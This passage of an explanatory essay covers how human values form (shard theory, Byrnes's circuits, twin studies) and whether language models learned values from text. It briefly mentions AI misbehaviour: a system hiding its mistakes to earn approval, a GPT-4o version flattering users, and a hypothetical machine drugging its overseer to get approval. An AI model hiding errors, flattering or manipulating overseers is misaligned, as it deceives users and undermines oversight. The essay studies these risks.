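Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from microprocessors to brains. Brain regions may be more specialised than parts of the chip, which would make some of the methods work better. But the chip has only one kind of transistor and behaves in exactly the same way every time, which should have made it easier to understand than a brain. Jonas and Kording also tested only some standard methods, so better ones might succeed. They suggest trying new methods on chips first, where researchers can check the answers.

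They also think that removing transistors would have revealed more about which ones do the adding if the chip had been repeating the same sum. They suggest that someone who understood binary arithmetic could go further and search for an adder directly, by controlling the inputs to one small part of the chip and watching its outputs. Someone searching a brain for values would similarly need a hypothesis about what a value does to recognise one.

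## Studying how people come to have values

Alignment researchers have proposed two hypotheses about how people come to have values. Turner and Pope, who urged their colleagues to study people as working examples, published shard theory in 2022. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who taught himself neuroscience largely to answer this question, proposed the other. According to both, broadly, a person's genes build a learning system and some circuits that produce reward, and the person's values result from experience training the learning system.

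In earlier sections, a reward function described what someone wants. In this account, "reward" means a signal inside the brain that strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before it, and a person can end up wanting something quite different from what first triggered that signal.

Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar because the nerves from the tongue always arrive in the same place. But each brain forms its own idea of a boss or a text message, so genes can't specify in advance which cells will represent those ideas, or wire a circuit to respond to them. Yet people feel ashamed when they remember a message they sent while drunk, which means innate circuits do come to respond to ideas that didn't exist when those circuits evolved. Byrnes calls the puzzle of how this happens the symbol grounding problem.

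### Shard theory

Turner and Pope define a value as an influence on someone's decisions that is active only in some situations. A shard is a collection of such influences that grew out of similar rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives friendship as an example. When a friend's smile produces reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. Over time these add up to a friendship shard.

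Turner and Pope's most detailed example is a baby who likes apple juice. She grabs a pouch in front of her, tastes sugar and becomes more likely to grab the next pouch she sees. Her brain is also learning to predict what she will see and feel next, so she comes to know that there is juice behind her without seeing it. One day she happens to turn round and drink it. The reward makes her more likely to turn round and grab, but only when she believes there is juice behind her. After many such steps she can make plans to get juice.

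The reward strengthened her thoughts about juice because those were active when it arrived. She had no thoughts about her reward circuit, so nothing taught her to want to set it off. Turner and Pope think this is one reason most adults wouldn't want a brain electrode that supplied constant reward. These adults can foresee that they would stop doing the things they care about.

Turner and Pope's evidence is mostly everyday behaviour. Many people would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but wouldn't send the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Turner and Pope suggest that people's rewards for helping children mostly came face to face, so the shard for helping children is most active when the child is there. Some people avoid the sweets aisle because they know that seeing sweets will tempt them. Nadia, who set a lock on her phone at noon and wanted to scroll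 at midnight, fits the same pattern.

These explanations came after the facts they explain, so they are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be. Turner and Pope point out that the theory does rule out some claims, such as that tall sunflowers make people timid, because no past reward could have produced such an influence. But they also found a study of pigeons that seems to contradict their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it. They admit they can't yet explain why an immediate reward should activate different shards from a delayed one.

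### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes sets out his account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in 2024. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts with largely random connections and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem is mostly innate. It makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and it triggers reflexes.

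The steering subsystem has crude senses of its own, which can detect a movement like a spider's or a pattern like a face. It connects to learned ideas through what Byrnes calls short-term predictors. Each predictor receives signals from the learning subsystem and learns to forecast one thing the steering subsystem is about to do. If the sight of a spider makes you jump, a predictor learns that the idea of a spider tends to come just before the jump. After that, hearing that there is a spider behind you can make you jump too. The genes only have to build the predictor and the jump, because the predictor learns which idea goes with the jump.

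These predictors can also produce reward, so a person can feel good or bad just by thinking. In a 2025 follow-up, *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains why this is useful. If the innate circuit responded only to visible spiders, you could stop feeling afraid by closing your eyes, and you would soon learn to do so.

Turner and Pope accept Byrnes's view that the cortex starts out random in its details, but they disagree with him about how much the genes contribute. They think a few crude circuits, such as one that responds to smiles, may be enough, and that learning supplies most of the complexity. Byrnes thinks caring about other people requires a specialised circuit, and he tries to say what it computes.

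### How Anna might have come to care

Anna, who gave two euros to the man outside the station, shows the difference. On Turner and Pope's account, her generosity might begin when she is three and gives her baby brother a biscuit. He smiles, a circuit that responds to smiles produces reward, and she becomes more likely to share. The same thing happens with cousins and classmates. She learns that people smile more when they are fed and safe, and comes to care about whether they are. Thirty years later the man holds out his cup, and what she has learned pushes her towards giving. A letter from a charity has less effect, because there is nobody in front of her.

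In Byrnes's account, which has more steps, the man looks up and Anna's brainstem detects a face. This switches on a signal that roughly means she is thinking of another person. For a fraction of a second her brain attends less to her own body, so any feeling active in her cortex comes from her idea of how he feels. A predictor that learned from her own discomfort now responds to his. Her steering subsystem contains no concept of a beggar, but the first signal and the predictor's output together indicate that somebody else feels bad.

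What happens next depends on whether she sees him as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake in the encounter. In simplified form,

reward = flag × stakes × friendliness × his apparent feeling

The flag is 1 if she is thinking of him as a person and 0 if she isn't. Suppose his feeling is −4, her friendliness towards him is 0.5 and the stakes are 1. The reward is then −2, which is unpleasant. If she gives him the coin and his feeling rises to 1, the reward rises to 0.5, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led her to give. If she had seen him as an enemy, with a friendliness of −0.5, his misery would have produced a reward of 2. Byrnes thinks this is where spite comes from.

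Looking away would also have worked, because it sets the flag to 0. *Social drives 1* lists several ways people escape the discomfort of sympathy, including thinking about something else, deciding that the sufferer is fine, and seeing the sufferer as less than a person. The same circuit could therefore teach one child to help people who are suffering and another to avoid them.

Byrnes also uses the circuit to explain why people want to be liked. It responds strongly to eye contact, and somebody who is looking at Anna is usually thinking about her. The circuit therefore rewards her when people feel good about her in particular, and she learns to seek those rewards. If he is right, the same few cells produced both her concern for the man and her embarrassment in front of her colleague, which nobody could distinguish using a camera outside the station.

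Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems but regards the circuit as speculative and oversimplified. He still calls the latest version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a sketch. As evidence that other animals have something similar, he cites experiments in which rats released other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards the trapped rats. He accepts that these results have simpler explanations. For example, a freed rat might squeak happily, and its rescuer might find the sound rewarding in itself.

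Experiments with people give better evidence that sympathy is partly learned. Wachtel, in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, describes one from the University of Southern California. Participants watched a cartoon character play with a dog or fall off a bike, and gained or lost something after each scene. Those who gained when the character was happy later reported more empathy for it. They were also more likely to choose gift cards it would enjoy, even when this meant losing points. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, argue that people can learn empathy by watching others.

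Neither experiment shows whether sympathy needs an innate circuit, since all the participants already had whatever circuits people are born with. Beren Millidge, another researcher who connects neuroscience with alignment, argued in 2023 that no special mechanism is necessary. In his view, a brain that has learned to respond to its own pain will also respond to someone else's because the two are similar. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that people easily learn to feel differently about similar things, and can love feta but dislike tofu. By his reasoning, a girl whose knee never hurts when her brother falls should learn to feel differently about his knee and hers, unless something keeps rewarding her for caring about both.

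The cartoon experiment is relevant here too, because people's concern for the character outlasted the rewards. But the test, a few more scenes and a choice of gift cards, may have been too short. If the concern faded after a year without rewards, Byrnes's argument would look stronger.

### What more people would add

To choose between these accounts, researchers would need to learn which reward signals are innate, what triggers them, and how learning connects them to an idea like another person's welfare. A reward for smiles, a penalty for the sound of crying, and Byrnes's circuit could each produce ordinary adult sympathy, like Anna's when she gives the man two euros, so watching a billion more people give would not show which one was responsible.

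Unusual people could be more informative. A child blind from birth has never seen a smile. If such children come to care about others in the usual way, sympathy can't depend on a circuit that recognises smiles by sight, though it might depend on one that recognises a warm voice.

All eight billion people have nearly the same design, so studying any number of them would not show what a mind with a different kind of reward system would come to value. But people differ in their genes, upbringing, injuries and culture, and in a population this size even a one-in-a-million condition affects about 8,000 people. Pope was right that people are separate data points, but most of them are similar, and the most useful ones to study may be those who differ most from the rest.

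Some tests need only a few hundred people. Byrnes suspects that people who are hard to excite respond to others mainly when someone makes eye contact or speaks to them directly. If so, they should care more about being admired, relative to their compassion, than other people do. He hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. A researcher could measure excitability from people's pupils and compare it with how they treat others. If the true correlation were 0.2, 400 people would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 0.05, though measuring their compassion well would be much harder than recruiting them.

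Other species might also differ in the part of the design that all humans share, so comparing them could show what studying more people can't. An essay in the magazine Asterisk about Byrnes's work suggests comparing the steering circuits of related animals with different social instincts.

### Twins, genes and brain injuries

Researchers already use differences between people to study empathy, and twins are the best-known case. As *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* explains, identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half. (More precisely, fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people.) If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity between identical twins comes from their genes:

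genetic share of variation ≈ 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents rated their children's empathy. The ratings correlated at 0.75 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives an estimate that genes account for 66% of the variation. The study's fuller model attributed 59% to genes, with a confidence interval from 39% to 79%, another 15% to the upbringing that twins share, and the rest to individual experience and measurement error.

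Estimates of the genetic share vary a good deal. *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge* cites a meta-analysis that put it at 35% and found almost no effect of shared upbringing. Parents may exaggerate how alike their identical twins are, which would make the genetic share look larger.

Even a perfect heritability estimate would tell us little about how empathy develops. Fuentes and Bird (2022) argue in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure* that heritability is a correlation and doesn't measure the contributions of nature and nurture. For example, genes build two hands in nearly everyone, but the number of hands people have is barely heritable because most people with only one hand lost the other in an accident. Similarly, if everyone were born with the same sympathy circuit, a twin study would not detect it.

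The opposite can happen too. Suppose one girl's genes make her cheerful, so people smile at her more and she gets more rewards for being kind. A twin study would count her kindness as genetic, although she learned it the way Turner and Pope describe. Shard theory is about how genes influence values and doesn't predict how much, though critics have cited the heritability of values against it. Twin studies within one country also miss the effects its culture has on everyone there.

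Genetic association studies look for places in the genome where differences in DNA tend to accompany differences in a trait. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* compared the genomes of 46,861 customers of the testing company 23andMe with their scores on an empathy questionnaire. No single place passed the study's threshold for significance. All the genetic variants in the analysis together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, much less than the twin studies suggest.

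A larger sample could help with this problem. The probability of getting the study's strongest signal by chance was 4.3 in 100 million, which narrowly missed the threshold of 2.5 in 100 million. If the effect is real and as large as it looks, a sample only a few per cent bigger would probably have been enough. But the strongest of many signals usually looks larger than it is, so the study might have needed many more people. Even a confirmed result would only identify a place in the genome. Researchers would still have to trace how it affects the brain, how this changes what a child finds rewarding, and how the child comes to care about strangers.

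Brain injuries come closer to an experiment, because they disable part of the brain. If damage to one area makes people worse at sharing others' feelings, and damage to another makes them worse at understanding others' thoughts, the two abilities must depend on partly separate circuits. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a 2026 review, draws a conclusion like this from studies of injuries, brain scans and brain stimulation.

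But a stroke or tumour is unlikely to destroy a very small group of neurons and spare everything around it. Byrnes thinks one such group, the roughly 30,000 neurons of the locus coeruleus, is the brain's main controller of arousal, which sets the stakes in his circuit. An injury in adulthood also shows only which parts of the brain a person needs in order to feel sympathy as an adult. Other parts may have been essential while she was learning to feel it but no longer matter.

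### Mapping the circuits

Byrnes suggests that researchers could find the signal that marks someone as a person by locating the cells in the steering subsystem that recognise faces, following their connections, and testing each group of cells they lead to. A complete map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, would make this much easier.

Researchers already have such a map for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. According to Asterisk, the fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region that learns associations. So even a very small brain can have many separate training signals. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly, and a person has about 86 billion, over 1,000 times as many as a mouse.

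Byrnes believes that a full mouse connectome is possible within years, and that with enough funding a human one could be ready before artificial general intelligence. The Asterisk essay gives a more cautious forecast, in which testing his theory would take several very large mapping projects, new research groups and more than a few years.

Partial brain maps already give some support to the idea that evolution put most of its detailed instructions in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The essay describes a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues catalogued the cell types in the mouse brain and found a disproportionate number in these regions. But these regions also control things like breathing and body temperature, so the variety of cell types doesn't show how many of them are involved in social rewards.

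Studies of particular circuits give more direct evidence. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive a mouse to seek company. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, and these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. So a reward signal can depend on both a comparison with a memory and social circumstances. These findings make the kind of mechanism Byrnes's proposal requires more plausible, but they don't show that human sympathy works that way.

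A connectome would be only a start, because a complete wiring diagram of the Atari chip did not explain how the chip ran *Donkey Kong*. A connectome also records one brain at one moment. To see how sympathy forms, researchers would have to compare brains before and after people learn it, and know what happened in between.

### Whether the mechanism would be worth copying

Many people who work on alignment doubt that knowing exactly how Anna came to care about the man would help. People have roughly equal power and need one another's cooperation, and they treat animals, which have much less power, far worse. A person who had always been able to crush any opposition might never have learned to care about anyone, and a very capable machine could be in that position.

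Turner and Pope reply that the same reasoning would have ruled out aeroplanes. The principles that keep a bird in the air also work for machines that lift hundreds of tonnes, though no bird can lift even one. Wilbur Wright watched birds roll from side to side by changing the angle of their wingtips, and he and his brother found a way to do the same with the wings of their aircraft. Some people care about animals that can do nothing for them, so some process makes them care. Turner and Pope argue that until we know what that process is, we can't tell whether it would work in a machine.

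This is a good reason to study the process, but the result may be discouraging. In Byrnes's circuit, people feel less sympathy for those who seem unimportant to them. If the stakes in Anna's encounter fell from 1 to 0.1, her discomfort at the man's misery would fall from 2 to 0.2. A machine with a faithful copy of the circuit might care less about people as it came to need them less. But an engineer who understood the circuit could hold the stakes at 1, which nobody could do from knowing only Anna's behaviour.

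Kindness may also depend more on institutions than on individual minds. A shop assistant may be honest because the manager counts the till every evening. If so, a machine with a perfect copy of her values might steal as soon as nobody could check. Turner and Pope answer that other people's approval and anger affect a person's values by producing rewards and penalties in the brain. A machine's trainers could supply these directly once they knew which ones mattered.

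I think this answers only half of the objection, because it covers rules that people come to believe in but not external checks. A locked till prevents theft whatever the shop assistant wants. Twin studies can't show how much honesty comes from belief and how much from such checks, because both twins live under the same laws. One would have to see what people do when the checks stop. Supplying approval as a reward is also dangerous, since a machine can earn approval by hiding its mistakes, as the system that failed to install CUDA did.

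The mechanism might also be too messy to copy. Turner used to think humans were hopelessly messy, but he now considers the evidence for this surprisingly weak, because simple rewards and a general learning process can produce complicated values. Byrnes's account allows for a messier mechanism. The Asterisk essay suggests that the brain may have hundreds or even thousands of predictors linking learned ideas to innate signals.

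An engineer wouldn't need all of these drives, and would presumably leave out hunger and spite. But choosing only the ones that sound nice could go badly wrong. *Social drives 1* observes that sympathy alone gives people a reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put him in a machine that simulates a pleasant life, whether or not he agrees. Byrnes thinks people mostly don't want to do this because they also care what others think of them. If he is right, a machine with sympathy but without that concern would be dangerous to unhappy people.

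How useful any of this would be also depends on how future AI systems learn. Byrnes expects the most capable ones to work like the brain, with a system that learns continuously and a separate source of reward. But according to the Asterisk essay, if large language models can reach general intelligence without such a design, his model of the brain won't be much use for AI safety.

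## Whether language models have already learned human values from text

Large language models learn from much of what people have written, and can discuss a broken promise or a family quarrel sensibly. Some people conclude that the models have largely reverse engineered human values as a by-product of learning to predict the next word.

The claim that a language model has already learned human values from text could mean that it can predict what people say about right and wrong, that it contains a representation of what they value, that those values influence how it acts, or that it judges well in situations nobody has written about. Any one of these could be true without the others.

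### What text adds to behaviour

Suppose Nadia asks her flatmate at noon to hide her phone at bedtime. At midnight she begs for it back, the flatmate refuses, and they quarrel. The flatmate describes the quarrel on r/AmItheAsshole, an internet forum where strangers decide who was at fault. Commenters can blame the writer, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

A log of Nadia's phone use shows only what she did and when. The comments also contain opinions about which of her actions were mistakes. Someone who writes that the flatmate did her a favour, because Nadia was thinking straight at noon, is stating a normative assumption. Ordinary words also carry such judgements. When a man does nothing for his sister's birthday, people who say he "forgot" it attribute this to a lapse, while people who say he "ignored" it attribute it to what he wanted.

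Text contains millions of examples of people applying the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann hoped would let us infer what people want. Their theorem that any wants can fit any behaviour still holds, because writing is behaviour too. If Nadia wanted to be exhausted and always wrote the opposite of what she wanted, her diary would read like the diary of someone who wanted sleep. To rule this out, we have to assume that people mostly mean what they write about their wants and mistakes, which is much easier to accept than a complete theory of human error.

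The claim that the judgements people voice are the right ones is harder to accept. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright classified enslaved people's desire to escape as a disease, which he called drapetomania. Most enslaved people had no chance to publish a reply, so a model trained on the medical writing of his time might have learned his view and had few examples of theirs. We can see his error partly because later writers rejected it, but we don't know which of today's judgements will look as bad.

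In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider a more general challenge from evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. If evolution gave nearly everyone the same unjustified bias, a model could learn that bias accurately from what people write, and training on more text would only reinforce it.

### Predicting what people say

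Delphi, an early attempt from 2021, was trained specifically on crowdsourced moral judgements. General-purpose models soon did well without this training. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether such results hold after small changes in wording. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios to alter the meaning. They then asked 374 Americans and four models to rate the acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original or the reworded versions.

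| Act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | +0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 | +3.86 |
| Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | +3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | +1.24 | −1.59 |

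The correlations between people's ratings and the models' were 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios and 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones. Rewording moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4, and those of Centaur, the model trained on psychological experiments, by 1.25. All four models were small or already dated in 2025, and a newer one might well distinguish "shaming" from "shaving". The results therefore only weakly support the paper's general conclusion about language models.

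They also show that ratings can correlate highly with people's without capturing how good or bad each act is. People rated 16 of the original acts clearly good and 14 clearly bad. A rater who gave every good act +4 and every bad act −4 would have a correlation of 0.99 with people's averages. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study led by Matthew Grizzard, which compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts higher and bad acts lower than people did.

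### The doctor who reported a fraud

If text teaches models to separate wants from mistakes, they should be able to say why somebody did something. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) tested this with a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. Depending on the version, the doctor stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had already rated the doctor's character and motives from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher asked five models the same questions, with each model playing 200 people of varied ages and backgrounds for each version of the story.

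The table shows how ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent, using the smaller group's version of the story:

| Rating | Change among people | Change among the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Has a good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted out of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted out of self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
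| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Like people, the models rated the doctor favorably for reporting the fraud, but they inferred different motives. People thought the doctor who reported it was no more eager to help others than the doctor who kept quiet, and somewhat more likely to be acting out of malice. Every model rated the doctor who reported it as more eager to help than the one who kept quiet. People who suspected malice also thought worse of the doctor's character, but this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

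The doctor was fictional, so there were no real motives to check the answers against, and the models may have been too generous or the people too cynical. But a model that is meant to have learned how people interpret each other's motives should have been as cynical as the people were. A follow-up tested four newer Claude models in October 2026 and reached the conclusion given in its title, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026).

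The possible causes Wu and Dreher mention include the original text, the training that chatbots get after learning to predict text, and the way models use rating scales. Since the text may not be the cause, a chatbot's moral opinions are poor evidence of what it learned from human writing alone.

### One verdict or many

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether models' moral judgments are consistent, using 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 on the forum Nadia's flatmate used. They had another model rewrite each dilemma in 11 ways, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models who was at fault.

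Trivial edits to a story, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were given the same story again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%. Changing the format of the question had a larger effect. In a smaller sample, the verdict stayed the same only about two thirds of the time when the prompt asked for the explanation first or put the instructions in a different place.

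People might also change their minds when a story is told in the third person, since a narrator's tone can be evidence about the narrator. A verdict that depends on whether the explanation comes first is much harder to defend. Anyone who wants to use a model's judgements to measure human values has to decide which format gives the real ones, just as we had to decide whether to trust Nadia at noon or at midnight.

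### Whose opinions the models predict

An average also hides disagreement. If half of a country rates divorce 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, a model that always answers 5 matches the average but gives an answer that nobody in the country gave. Wu and Dreher cite a comparison of 15 models with seven major social surveys, in which the models' answers varied too little and reproduced changes over time poorly.

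Results across cultures are mixed. Atari and colleagues found in 2023 that models often disagree with people outside Western, educated and relatively rich societies. Schröder and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which models failed to reproduce cultural diversity even when told whom to imitate, and a 2025 study in which GPT-4o's moral reasoning agreed well with that of people from various cultures.

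Further training may help. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites a study by Suh and colleagues in which further trained models accurately reproduced the spread of people's answers. This training needs records of what particular groups said, so it has the same problems as surveys, including who answered them.

Human labels were also useful for a simpler task, recognising that a text expresses a moral concern at all. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.81 out of 1 on Reddit comments after training on people's labels. The score combines how many of the moral comments a model finds with how often it is right when it flags a comment as moral. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, scored 0.77. It flagged 63% of the comments that people had labelled as having no moral content.

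### Finding the concept inside the model

In his 2020 post *Alignment By Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked whether a model that predicts people well must contain their values. He imagined a simulation of every molecule in some human beings. The simulation would predict everything they did, so their values must be in it somewhere. But to tell a machine to serve those values, we would have to say which patterns of molecules they were. Wentworth argues that good prediction guarantees the values are in the model, but that the hard part is identifying them.

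He thought neural networks might make this easier. Researchers had found networks in which a single artificial neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responded to trees, without anyone having programmed in the idea of a tree. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant from far away and discards the rest. A tree's height and species might matter to someone across a field, but the position of each molecule doesn't. A network with limited capacity benefits from learning such summaries.

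Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would contain a similarly simple representation of human values. He later clarified that this estimate was mainly about the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%, but said he was less sure about the values themselves. He also warned that researchers might not recognise a simple representation even if it exists, because nobody knows what sort of object a value is.

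*Value Entanglement* (2026) had models rate the morality of actions and, separately, the grammar of sentences, both on a scale from −10 to 10. People can see that a sentence about a murder is grammatical even though murder is wrong. According to the paper's subtitle, some models conflate different kinds of good, so a researcher who found a signal for "good" in one of them might have found something much broader than moral approval.

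If a model already has a concept of what is good for people, feedback from raters could teach it to act on that concept. But the model may also have a concept of what pleases raters. Suppose the answer that is better for people is also the one raters prefer in 98% of comparisons, and raters prefer a flattering answer in the other 2%. A set of 50 ratings would include only about one where the rater chose flattery, which could be a careless mistake. A million ratings would include about 20,000, so more feedback would push the model towards acting on what pleases raters.

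Wentworth therefore hoped for data good enough to favour human values over unrelated goals, but too noisy to reveal how the raters worked. He conceded that no such data might exist. He gave this approach a 10 to 20% chance of success if the simple representation existed, and about 10% overall.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

One could skip the search and ask the model what is good. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 could already answer such questions about as well as an average person. He thought this should make alignment look easier to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had long stressed how complex human values are. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a wish-granting device gets somebody's mother out of a burning building by hurling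 her out, because the wish didn't specify that she should survive.

Barnett's argument concerned what MIRI called value identification, the problem of producing a function that people can consult to learn how good any outcome is. A machine could understand human values without solving this problem, because it might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gave its answers openly, and Barnett expected its successors to serve as an adequate function of this kind. Developers would then only have to make a machine care about the function's output, which is a much simpler target than everything people value. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about anyone, or that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand people.

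Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was giving it the right preferences, and that complexity mattered because there was so much to specify. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are welcome but don't solve the main problem. He also objected that any such function has to exist somewhere physically. If it is a person pressing a button, a machine that aims to get the button pressed may do best by drugging the person.

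Barnett replied that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. He was also more optimistic about keeping control of the button, because judging work is usually easier than producing it, and tools without goals of their own could help people judge it.

Another participant in the debate pointed out that as a model learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier to specify, including bad ones. The important question is whether "what is good for people" becomes easier to specify faster than "what people will approve of", and GPT-4's good answers don't show that it does.

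I think Barnett was right that current models make the wish-granting device a poor picture of how AI systems fail. If you tell them to get someone's mother out of a fire, you don't need to add that she should live. But Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, pointed out that using their judgements as a target only works if those judgements stay good when a powerful system searches hard for whatever scores highest. Suppose a model judges plans well but gives its top score to one disastrous plan in 10,000. A person choosing among ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering one. A system that searches 100,000 plans will find about ten, all with the top score.

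As evidence that today's models are motivated by human values, Barnett could point out that they usually do what users mean. A counterexample is the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, even though it could presumably have explained what was wrong with flattery. Neither kind of behaviour settles the question, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to machines. A model's helpful record is compatible with concern for its users, a desire for high ratings, or nothing we would call a desire. One commenter made the same point to Barnett's critics by asking how they knew that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and didn't share them.

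### Situations nobody has written about

Barnett asked Soares to name something that people could do but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted it would reach ideas like Yudkowsky's later proposal that such machines should aim for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Soares called this only a tangential test of moral judgement, but it would at least keep the model from repeating an answer it had read.

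Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match people's judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. Such tests can't show what a model would do where there are no human judgements to match.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) tests a harder task, finding options that a two-way dilemma leaves out. It scores people and models from 0 to 100 on criteria drawn from three ethical theories, such as honesty, long-term benefit and practical wisdom. GPT-5 averaged 89, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 83 and people averaged 74. On practical wisdom, GPT-5 scored 79 and people scored 59. But philosophers have written about these criteria for centuries, so a model can learn from text what a good answer sounds like. The scores don't measure whether its suggestions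 would work for the people in the dilemma.

A historical version of Soares's test would be more informative. Researchers could train a model on text written before 1950 and ask it whether surgeons may take the heart of a patient whose brain has died while a machine keeps him breathing. Hardly anyone had faced that question by then, and we know how people answered it later. The model's answer would still be hard to grade, because American doctors were proposing in 1968 to treat such patients as dead, while Japan did not allow transplants from them until 1997.

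## What a working attempt would need

Anyone designing a study to show that billions of people are enough to reverse engineer human values would have to say in advance what they expect to recover, how they will measure it, which experiments they will run and what they will count as a mistake. They would also need a rule for combining the values of people who disagree, and a test that could prove them wrong.

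### Deciding what to recover

Preferences are easier to measure than values, but satisfying them doesn't always make people better off. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, says this is because people may be misinformed or may have adapted their preferences to what they can get. A man who has never been able to afford a dentist may have stopped wanting to see one, and a longer record of his spending would only make it look more certain that he doesn't want dental care.

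The format used to represent values matters too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that values are hard to distinguish from other signals in utility functions, rankings and free text. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, add that values depend on context, differ between people and change over time. A usable description of values therefore has to specify the person, the time and the circumstances.

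For Nadia, who scrolls in bed on 80% of nights, the target could be whether she would keep a bedtime phone lock after trying a week with it and a week without. This is much narrower than "Nadia's values", but it is what an assistant needs to know before it turns off her wifi. It also follows *Human-AI Complementarity*, which argues that something counts as a human value only if some human would endorse it, at least under the best conditions.

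### Beliefs, hesitation and hindsight

Nadia may prefer the phone, she may be present-biased and give too little weight to tomorrow, or she may be wrong about what scrolling does to her. For the third explanation, suppose the phone is worth 3 to her and feeling rested is worth 4, but she thinks an hour of scrolling has only a 40% chance of leaving her tired. She then expects to lose 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 by scrolling, so scrolling comes out ahead by 1.4, exactly as in the other two explanations. If scrolling always leaves her tired, she would do it on only 27% of nights once she knew that.

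A person's choices don't reveal what she believes, but a researcher can ask her. Manski argued in 2004 that economists should ask people for their expectations as percentages instead of assuming that people know the odds. Researchers have to interpret the answers carefully, because someone who says 50% may only mean that she has no idea, and the question may make her think about a factor such as tiredness for the first time.

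Response times can show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose Ben orders tea after some hesitation on 60% of mornings and coffee at once on the other 40%. He may prefer tea by 1 on tea mornings and coffee by 3 on coffee mornings. On average he would then prefer coffee by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, although applying the softmax rule to his orders would suggest that he prefers tea. The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in 2021 that response times can reveal preferences without assuming how people's choices vary, provided that people decide faster when their preference is stronger.

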